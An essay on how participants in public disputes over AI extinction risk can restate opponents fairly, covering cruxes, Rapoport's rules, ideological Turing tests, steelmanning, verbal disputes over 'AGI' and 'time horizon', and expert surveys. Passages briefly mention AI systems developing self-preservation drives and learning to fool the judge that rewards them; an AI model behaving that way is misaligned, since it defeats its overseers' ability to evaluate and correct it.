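# Norms for clarifying an opponent's claims in public disputes over AI risk

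## What does it mean to state an opponent's claim fairly?

Norms for clarifying an opponent's claims are rules that people in a dispute adopt to make sure they answer what the other side said. By one account, theologians at the medieval University of Paris followed such a rule: nobody could reply until he had repeated the last argument to its owner's satisfaction. Modern proposals range from sending a critic's draft to its target to joint research projects and staged debates. The public argument over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity has a particular need of them, because opinion there covers almost the whole scale. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks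 behind today's systems, puts it at effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

An invented example shows how two people can each rebut a claim the other did not make. Vera, a columnist, writes that AGI could wipe out humanity and that the laboratories should stop until they can show that they control what they build. Tomas, who teaches machine learning, replies that a language model feels no hatred and has no reason to attack anyone. Vera had said nothing about hatred; she worries about a system that pursues some goal competently and treats people as an obstacle. She answers that Tomas would evidently leave the companies to police themselves. He had not mentioned regulation, and he favours strict liability for harm.

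AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though its exact meaning is disputed. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose Vera's P(doom) is 20% and Tomas's is 1%. In the usual terms, she is "concerned" and he is "sceptical".

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but studies define the term differently and writers switch between definitions. Lohn (2026) complains about imprecise terms in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but the brief contains this mistake too. It first gives one group's figure of 0.25 as a probability of existential catastrophe, and some pages later as a probability of extinction by 2100. Those are different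 events, since civilisation could collapse for good with people still alive. A newspaper columnist could make the same mistake.

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change the person's view on the disputed question. Suppose Tomas says 1% mainly because he expects operators will always be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. If someone persuaded him otherwise, he would raise his number, so that expectation is a crux for him. His belief that newspapers exaggerate is not a crux, because he could give it up and still say 1%. If Vera's 20% also depends on whether operators can always switch off such a system, the two have a double crux. The term also refers to the exercise of looking for one together.

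### Four sources of disagreement

Vera and Tomas may mean different things by "AGI". He pictures a better chatbot, while she pictures something closer to the definition Field used, AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. If that is their only difference, the dispute is verbal and will end once both stop using the word. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the disagreement over AI risk but doesn't estimate how much. It would be surprising if they explained a gap between zero and 99%.

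They may also disagree about facts, including facts about systems that nobody has built yet. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine-learning credentials and got only 111 replies, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Among those who answered, 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. On a five-point scale of agreement, the off-switch statement averaged 1.29 among safety researchers and 2.93 among academics. Evidence could in principle settle these claims, and a good deal seems to depend on them.

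Field found that such beliefs are correlated. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the off switch would work and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Another group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control. These correlations can't show which beliefs are cruxes, because a crux is a claim about what would happen to one belief if another changed. Tomas might believe the off switch would work because he already thinks the danger is small, in which case refuting that belief wouldn't change his 1% estimate.

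People who agree about the risk can still disagree because their values differ. Vera and Tomas could both put it at 5%, but she thinks no benefit justifies a one-in-twenty gamble with everybody's life, while he is thinking of the patients whom AI-designed medicines would save. Field asked respondents when they would like people to build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible, and found little consensus within or between professional groups. Different forecasts must explain some of that spread, but some would presumably remain even if everyone agreed on the forecasts.

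The most easily overlooked source of disagreement is how much weight each side gives to theoretical argument. Lohn discusses a study in which concerned participants trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while sceptical ones doubted that such arguments were much use. This matters because doubts about each step compound. If each step of a five-step argument has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before, the whole argument has a 59% chance; at 70% a step, it has a 17% chance. A sceptic may also object to the whole procedure without being able to name a faulty step, because he thinks long chains of reasoning about unprecedented events have a poor record. Vera will find this maddening, because when she asks which premise he rejects, he has no particular one in mind.

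Lohn's own proposal shows how a single probability can hide the place where two people differ. He describes a six-sided die with three visible faces, one carrying a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, and four faces in six could have one, which makes the plausibility of a star 4/6. Lohn writes an expert's state of mind in the same way, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then

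$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

and ignorance drops out of it altogether.

A sceptic might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and a concerned person C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.25, the same 250-fold gap as between the two groups in the study. They see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe but differ over how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know. Lohn made up these triplets to show what is mathematically possible, and he infers from the reasons the groups gave that they also differed about the case for catastrophe. Still, the example is a warning to Vera, who could spend a column giving reasons for alarm that Tomas already accepts.

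### Restating the other side

The best-known procedure for restatement comes from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and social psychologist, by way of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, sets it out, a critic should go through four steps in order:

1. Restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent would say "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
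2. List the points of agreement, especially any that most people would not share.
3. Mention anything the opponent has taught you.
4. Only then rebut or criticise.

Vera would do this by writing, before she objects to anything, something like, "Tomas thinks that present systems have no goals of their own, that operators will still be able to shut down any that misbehave, and that the law should make companies pay for the harm they do." She could add that she agrees about liability. After writing that, she would find it hard to accuse him of wanting companies to police themselves.

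Dennett recommends the rules as an antidote to caricature, and thinks they also make the opponent a receptive audience. He admits that following them is always something of a struggle for him. Even so, he thinks a critic who finds an obvious contradiction should point it out forcefully.

In his own 1960 version, which drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers's therapeutic methods, Rapoport asked debaters not only to restate the other position but also to identify the circumstances in which it is valid and to look in themselves for the faults they see in their opponents. Rhetoric teachers who took up the approach meant it for two people trying to understand each other. A public dispute over AI also has readers, and Vera may care much more about them than about Tomas. If she never hoped to persuade him, making him receptive matters little to her, which weakens one reason for the rules. But her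 readers may know his view only from her account, which strengthens another.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observes that almost nobody follows the first rule in scientific and philosophical debates, and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. But when somebody does follow it, it saves him a lot of time, because he often has to form a quick impression of a debate he doesn't know. On that view, a good restatement mainly helps outsiders.

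Rapoport's rules don't say who judges whether a restatement is good enough. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test on Econlib (2011), in response to Paul Krugman's claim in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would be judged to understand the other side better. Caplan called this an ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in conversation.

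Caplan wanted the test to show more than comprehension. He argued that it counts somewhat against a position if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and in its favour if nearly everyone who learns to explain it comes to agree. He acknowledged that this criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views, and that a fair comparison needs people of the same kind and field. The inference has other problems. Members of a minority pick up the majority's arguments by living among them, which gives them an advantage on the test that doesn't come from wisdom. And if a question has one right answer and twenty wrong ones, a person who is right may know each of the wrong ones only in outline. The test is better at checking comprehension than at measuring objectivity.

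*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) tested how well people can imitate their opponents' arguments. It recruited 600 people in Britain, a hundred from each side of the arguments over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each wrote three reasons that somebody on their own side might give and three that somebody on the other side might give. Another 600 people then rated the reasons. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitation at least as much as they agreed with reasons from people who really held the view. The study found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics, and writers who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. It doesn't show whether the understanding or the respect came first.

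Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result for American party politics. Members of each party wrote statements as themselves or as the other side. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read sixteen statements and guessed which were fake, with a bonus of up to four dollars for guessing well. Both parties passed, meaning that readers could not reliably tell the fake statements from the real ones.

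Those results are encouraging, but people in the AI dispute would probably do worse. Anyone in Britain could list three reasons for leaving the European Union because they had heard them for years. The case for AI danger rests on less familiar ideas, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never met that term or knew it only by name. Listing three short reasons also falls well short of identifying a crux, since Tomas might repeat Vera's slogans perfectly without knowing which one she would give up last.

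### Steelmanning and the objection to it

Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing argument, whether or not the opponent holds it. The word plays on "straw man", a weak version set up to be easily refuted. Many people treat steelmanning as a mark of good faith, and it sounds like a more generous version of Rapoport's first step. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that it is different from that step and often does harm.

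Bensinger says that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who replaces a weak claim with a stronger, related one has changed the subject, usually without saying so. Suppose Vera finds the off-switch argument hopeless and generously answers a better one, that competition between companies will weed out dangerous systems. Even if her reply is excellent, her readers now think Tomas believes in competition, Tomas's actual reason goes unexamined, and if the off-switch argument is a mistake, he has lost a chance to find out. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger wants most arguments to focus on learning about the subject itself, passing each other's ideological Turing tests and finding cruxes. These tests concern the substance of a view,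 not whether someone can mimic its jargon.

Bensinger is even more critical of the word "charity", which people use both for being friendly and for being accurate about others. Someone can be friendly and still be wrong about what you think. He wants people to pursue both civility and accurate restatement, as separate goals.

Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, ranks steelmanning above passing an ideological Turing test. The test measures how well you understand someone else's view of the world, and Davis says he would usually rather understand the world itself. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, for example, and sees no urgent reason to learn. If a critic makes a flawed objection to his ideas, he wants to repair the objection and respond to the stronger version, because he might learn something from it. Programmers routinely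 do this with code, accepting a colleague's suggestion with changes, without causing offense. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before they speak, because that would make it harder for people to tell him about his mistakes.

One point in his favour applies to AI in particular. In Field's survey, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who find the opening arguments unconvincing may stop reading while those who are convinced continue. The survey results fit both explanations. If the second is right, sceptics will always seem underread and their objections will be less developed than they could be, so anyone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should help develop those objections.

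Davis concedes that a self-described steelmanner may build an argument worse than the original, and that asking for a restatement is then the right remedy. This can easily happen when the two sides start from very different assumptions, because the version that looks strongest to the steelmanner is the one that fits what they already believe. In a public dispute about what a named person thinks, Bensinger's position seems stronger to me, because readers take "she believes" as a report of her view, and a report should be true. Steelmanning does no harm there if the writer labels it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger also quotes, suggests telling the opponent that you disagree with their reason for X but will grant X because of another argument, Y, and then asking if that is enough to move on, which the opponent has to be free to refuse.

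### What it can mean to change a mind

Suppose Vera and Tomas follow all this advice and somebody asks whether it worked. Several different things could have happened:

- Tomas updates, moving from 1% to 4%.
- The two converge, so that the 19 points between them shrink. One person can do all the moving.
- Neither moves, but readers who followed the exchange do.
- Vera withdraws her sentence about companies policing themselves. She has corrected an error, and both probabilities stay where they were.
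- Vera can now explain the off-switch argument as Tomas would, and she still thinks it is wrong.

People who say that a method "works" often mean one of these things but have evidence for another. For instance, the British study of ideological Turing tests found people who understood their opponents well and still disagreed with them. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment in which 203 people debated or wrote, for their own side or the opposite one, to test whether arguing the other case reduces hostility. Hostility is worth reducing, but it isn't on the list above, and a fall in it would not show that anyone had changed a belief about the issue.

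The size of an update depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose Tomas raises his probability that civilisation will end from 1% to 4%, and Vera lowers hers from 20% to 17%. Each has moved three percentage points, but his odds have roughly quadrupled while hers have fallen by about a fifth. If a study reports only percentage points, the two changes will look equal, which hardly seems right when Tomas now thinks the outcome is four times as likely as he did before.

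It is also hard to tell what caused a change in people's estimates. The simplest design is to ask people for their probability, put them through a debate or a workshop, and ask again. Any difference is weak evidence that the debate or workshop had an effect, because the answer might have changed anyway, for example if a new AI system came out in the meantime. People chosen for their extreme answers also tend to give milder ones the next time, since extreme answers are partly due to chance. Brand and colleagues mention two more problems with asking people about themselves: participants answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions, and they behave as they think the researcher wants, which is easy to guess after a workshop on open-mindedness.

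A control group solves much of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to the workshop or to a comparable activity that leaves out the part being tested, then subtract the control group's change from the workshop group's. If the workshop group falls from 20% to 15% and the control group falls from 20% to 16%, the workshop accounts for only one point of the five-point drop. Field's survey used this design. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short, randomly assigned text, which was either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The comparison accounts for the passage of time and the effect of answering twice. It can't fully remove the effect of wanting to please the researchers, because people who read a warning can guess its purpose.

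Two people can converge on a wrong number. Lohn distinguishes pooling the judgements of independent experts, which adds evidence, from finding the common ground between experts who have read the same articles, which does not. In his example, two experts are each 70% ignorant and differ slightly about the rest. If they are treated as independent, one standard rule for combining their views reduces the ignorance to about 50%. If they are treated as readers of the same articles, they reach a shared position but remain 70% ignorant. Vera and Tomas are closer to the second case, because they have mostly read the same articles.

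Forecast scoring illustrates the same point. Suppose the outcome counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each forecast's penalty is the square of its distance from the outcome. If Vera and Tomas meet exactly halfway, at 10.5%, their average penalty falls whichever way things turn out. This follows from averaging alone, so it would happen even if they exchanged no arguments. But one of them still does worse by moving. If no catastrophe comes, Tomas's penalty rises from 0.0001, had he stayed at 1%, to about 0.011.

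## How do misread terms derail disputes about AI danger?

Averaging Vera's 20% with Tomas's 1% makes sense only if both numbers refer to the same event. If Vera and Tomas mean different things by "AGI", some of the gap between their numbers isn't a disagreement. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out how much in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).

Chalmers begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. The people arguing agree about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so once they separate the two senses they have nothing left to argue about.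 Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about what a word means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that, and partly verbal when it arises only partly from that.

Asking both sides for definitions often fails, because people can use a word perfectly well without being able to define it. Chalmers's "method of elimination" gets around this:

1. Bar the contested word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
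2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence on which the two sides still disagree and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If you find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about that sentence instead. If you can't, it probably was.

"Part of" here means that if the two sides agreed that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the original was true, and if they agreed that it was false, they would agree that the original was false. This is nearly the definition of a double crux, so when the test fails to dissolve a dispute, it should at least identify something worth arguing about. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, the two sides bar that word too and repeat the test.

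Chalmers calls his shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" the subscript gambit. The two sides label their definitions X₁ and X₂, then ask whether they disagree about anything involving X₁ or X₂.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. The contradiction disappears when Albert has to say "acoustic vibrations" and Barry "auditory experiences". Yudkowsky warns against simply substituting a new word, and wants people to describe what they expect to observe. He adds that a shared word can also hide disagreement. If some futurists were asked whether we will have artificial intelligence within thirty years, he guesses that at least half would say yes and congratulate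 each other, though they might be expecting quite different things.

Chalmers allows two kinds of exception. A word may be so basic that nobody can state the issue without it, as might happen with "good" in a language with no other moral term. He thinks this is rare in English. Much more often, people have good reason to care about the word itself. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and a historian may need to know what somebody meant by a phrase.

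### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. We are bad at chess, for instance, because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He said we don't notice this specialisation because we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many we can't imagine (Fast Company, 2025).

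Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are extremely general because they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess in the first place. The Decoder quotes both men in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

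To apply the test, bar "general", "universal" and "AGI". The two men could then argue about these sentences:

1. With unlimited time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything that a computer can compute.
2. With the time and memory they really have, people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.
3. Engineers can build machines that match people at everything people do with their minds.
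4. Language models will develop into such machines.
5. Such machines would try to take control.

Hassabis asserted the first sentence and LeCun the second, and both can be true. For example, a rule might assign yes or no to every setting of forty on-off switches and follow no simpler pattern. The full list of answers would have about a trillion lines, and a person reading one line a second would need about 35,000 years to finish it. Nobody will ever learn such a rule, although somebody with unlimited time and paper could. Hassabis had conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

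LeCun co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which answers Hassabis by name. LeCun and his co-authors doubt the first sentence, but they are willing to grant it for the sake of argument and say that it misses the point. By Chalmers's test, the sentence isn't part of the dispute, because LeCun would still object to the word "general" after accepting it.

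They don't disagree about the third sentence either. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said he hated the term AGI but thought human-level intelligence in machines was possible. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The machine LeCun hopes for would therefore do at least as much as Hassabis's AGI, so if AGI frightens Vera, the new name shouldn't reassure her.

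LeCun has said different things about whether the dispute was over words. In a reply to Hassabis on X, he called it largely a matter of vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". Goldfeder and colleagues agree in part. They blame much of the wider argument about AI's future on terminology. They sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether it must cover all tasks, all important tasks, all human tasks or all important human tasks, which gives eight possible meanings even before the question of danger comes up. But they deny having confused two kinds of intelligence, and they reject the charge that their complaint is merely semantic, because researchers who misname their goal may pursue the wrong one.

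That is a fair reply, and Chalmers's view allows for it, since the name of a goal can matter in practice. It also changes the subject to whether researchers should aim for one system that does everything or a collection of specialists. That is a good question, and the paper's main example of a successful specialist, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, comes from Hassabis's own company. But nobody can answer it by finding out whether humans are "really" general.

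The two men still disagree about the fourth sentence, though by less than the tone of the exchange suggests. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that we won't get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (making large language models bigger). Hassabis could accept that, since at Davos he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, such as better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. LeCun also makes the stronger claim that the whole approach is wrong and that progress requires systems that learn to predict the physical world. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said it was "complete BS" to count on language models reaching human level. Hassabis, meanwhile, has grown more confident. At Davos he spoke of five to ten years, and in October *The Free Press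 Journal* reported that he expected AGI within two or three.

One of LeCun's arguments for the stronger claim is mathematical. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a probability *e* of being a mistake from which the answer can't recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* fragments is right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model gets one fragment in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments is entirely correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 fragments almost never is. This calculation is weak because it assumes that mistakes are independent and final, so it doesn't apply to a model that checks and repairs its work.

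Hardly any of this bears on the fifth sentence, the one that matters for AI danger. LeCun is calm because of a separate belief, that intelligence doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate. In October 2026 he still professed "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Hassabis, by contrast, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. LeCun still expects somebody to build machines as capable as people by another route, so his case against language models, even if correct, gives Vera no reason to relax except about the date. One respondent to Field's survey complained that people assume the warnings are only about language models.

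The word "AGI" makes such mix-ups likely because its meaning keeps changing. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it was once a term for technical papers. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. Two people can therefore seem to use the word in the same sense and still disagree because one of them learned it in 2019, when its meaning was different.

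### Two meanings of an AI's "time horizon"

LeCun's formula implies that AI systems will struggle with long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures something close to this with a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on its largely software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The formula fits this only if the error rate has fallen about as fast as the tasks have grown, and in that case it sets no fixed limit on task length. LeCun can still reply that software is a kind of text and that he expects language models to fail in the physical world.

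Forecasters extend METR's trend to estimate when AI could take over programmers' work, and some of their models allow the horizon to become infinite, which sounds like nonsense to many people. One dispute concerns the forecasts behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces part of that dispute to two meanings of "horizon".

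In one sense, a task's length measures how hard the task is in itself, perhaps by the number of steps or subtasks it contains. An infinite horizon is absurd in this sense, because a machine that had one would have to be able to do anything at all. However good a machine is at factoring large numbers, somebody can always write down a larger one, and the same goes for most kinds of problem.

In the other sense, which METR and the forecasters use, a task's length is the time it takes people who succeed at it, so factoring a number that no human could factor has no length. An AI has an infinite horizon if it can complete, reliably enough, every task that people can complete, however long it takes them. "Infinite" here means that the AI has reached the end of the scale, and it could still fail at tasks that no human can do. The scale in these forecasts covers coding, so the AI might also be poor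 at other work, such as running a hospital.

Chalmers's subscript gambit works well here. It labels the human-relative measure horizon₁ and the measure of intrinsic difficulty horizon₂. Anyone who thinks machines will one day outperform people at every coding task already accepts that horizon₁ will become infinite, and nobody in the dispute needs to claim that horizon₂ will. The remaining question is the shape of horizon₁'s growth curve until then.

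If the horizon doubles with every fixed amount of progress, it grows very large but is always finite. To reach infinity after a finite amount of progress, each doubling has to come more easily than the last. Suppose the first takes one unit of progress and each later one takes 10% less. Then all the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

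units. The forecasters measure progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They originally gave a 45% weight to this kind of faster-than-exponential growth and now think they should have given it more. Apart from the argument that a machine better than people at every length must have an infinite horizon₁, they reason that going from tasks of 1,000 years to tasks of 2,000 years depends more on general skill at long projects than going from one minute to two does. An AI that acquires that skill should therefore improve at many long tasks at once.

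A critic who distinguishes the two meanings can still object to this because nobody has ever finished a 1,000-year task, so the time a successful person would take is a guess. The forecasters say they see the appeal of measuring intrinsic difficulty but haven't found a version precise enough to use.

They also count a success only if the AI works as fast as a typical human colleague and uses no more than its share of computing power, which METR doesn't require. METR might therefore give a model a longer horizon than they would, and the two figures wouldn't conflict. People comparing a forecast with a measurement can easily miss this difference.

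### Disputes over what somebody said

On 29 March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky argued that a proposed six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems was too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

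Some critics thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes on data centres in his 2023 Time article. He denied having proposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and the text supports him. An airstrike is ordinarily a conventional attack, and accepting some risk of nuclear war is different from recommending it, just as a person who drives a friend to hospital accepts some risk of a crash without recommending one.

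The misreading is understandable, though. Yudkowsky mentioned the airstrike and the nuclear exchange close together and didn't say who would fire the first missile. He also wrote that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", which is alarming even when read correctly. Without the phrase "nuclear strikes", there is still a serious disagreement about whether states should threaten to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres, knowing that it might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The answer depends on how likely retaliation is, how likely unrestricted AI development is to kill everyone, and whether the threat would make anyone stop. Critics who accused him of wanting nuclear strikes let his defenders win by pointing to the text, and the policy he had proposed went unexamined.

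Matthew Barnett's argument with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was harder to sort out. MIRI's researchers had stressed for years how complicated human values are. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes but ignores anything left unsaid. When a man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her clear. The essay concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

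By 2023, OpenAI's leading language model, GPT-4, could discuss such a case sensibly, and its answers would clearly reflect that the man wanted his mother alive. In October that year, Barnett, an AI researcher, published *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that part of what MIRI had called difficult had turned out to be fairly easy, and that its researchers should say so and become somewhat more optimistic.

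Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was making a superintelligence care about what people approve of. He had never expected it to have trouble predicting what they approve of. Human values are complicated, so engineers would have to instil something complicated in the machine, and he thought they had no dependable way to instil even something simple. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made the same distinction between knowing and caring ten years earlier in a post called *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*.

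Barnett answered that he hadn't accused them of saying otherwise. If everyone stops using phrases like "learn human values", three claims appear:

- An advanced AI will be able to predict which outcomes people would approve of.
- Before AI becomes dangerous, people will have a usable procedure that judges outcomes about as well as a person would.
- An advanced AI will act so as to bring about the outcomes people approve of.

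Both sides accepted the first claim, and neither thought it guaranteed the third. Barnett was talking about the second, which he thought MIRI's older writings had treated as a large part of the problem. He also thought people could now come close to such a procedure by asking GPT-4. Many replies defended MIRI against the charge of having denied the first claim, a charge he hadn't made.

Two disagreements remain after this sorting. One is historical, about whether MIRI had said that the second claim would be hard to make true. Chalmers's test can't settle that, because it would bar the old wording, which is the evidence. This is one of his cases in which words matter. The authors' later account deserves weight but can't be final, since people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Sentences like the one about wishes fit either interpretation, because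 if a safe wish must contain that much, the difficulty could lie in writing it down or in getting a machine to act on it.

The other disagreement is about how much a decent judge of outcomes will help in the future, if people do have one. An optimist would use it to train more powerful systems by rewarding results it rates highly. A pessimist expects those systems to learn to satisfy the judge, which may differ from doing what people want once the systems are clever enough to fool it. This disagreement seems to me more valuable than the one over what a 2007 essay implied, because researchers can run experiments on how training works.

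### Unfamiliar words and low concern

All these people knew the vocabulary well, but Field's survey found that many machine learning experts don't. The survey's most quotable statistic is itself a misreading. The abstract says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the body of the paper shows that 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well. In the table of results, 63% had "never heard of" it or had "only heard of" it. The 63% is the figure to use, with the table's wording attached.

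In the same table, 33% of the experts gave one of those two answers about the AI alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's old proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The experts did not do much better on some standard machine-learning terms. For example, 43% gave one of those answers about empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data.

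People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents expected AI systems to have drives towards self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most barely knew the term. A safety researcher who hears "I've never heard of instrumental convergence" should describe the idea before assuming that the other person hasn't considered it.

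Field names his two clusters of correlated beliefs "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". The second includes the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. He concludes that experts fall into two world views, but his results show only that certain answers tend to go together. He linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a low threshold on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The camps also overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it, so dividing everyone in the debate into doomers and deniers misdescribes people who hold both views.

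People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with the term, so 15% is about four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

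Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. His data can't show this, because they are correlations from a single survey and would look the same if worry led people to the literature. Safety researchers alone may also account for much of the pattern. They made up 9% of the sample, most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study, and both the vocabulary and the concern come with their job. The warnings he gave some respondents to read changed their answers little, if at all, which gives little reason to think that missing information was the main obstacle.

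The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar than others with the concepts of empirical machine learning. Tomas could just as easily cite that correlation and say that Vera is afraid of AI because she has never trained a model.

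## Should a critic show the draft to the person criticised?

In a pre-publication check, a critic shows a critique to the person or organisation criticised before publishing it. For example, Vera could email Tomas a draft column that accuses him of leaving AI companies to police themselves. He would reply that he favours strict liability, and she would cut the accusation. The check requires only an email and some time to wait for a reply, but many critics object to it.

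Showing the draft to the person criticised lets them judge whether the critic has restated their view accurately, a check that Rapoport's rules lack. They aren't impartial, since they may want to disown a view that now embarrasses them, but nobody is better placed to notice when the critic has attributed to them a view they never held.

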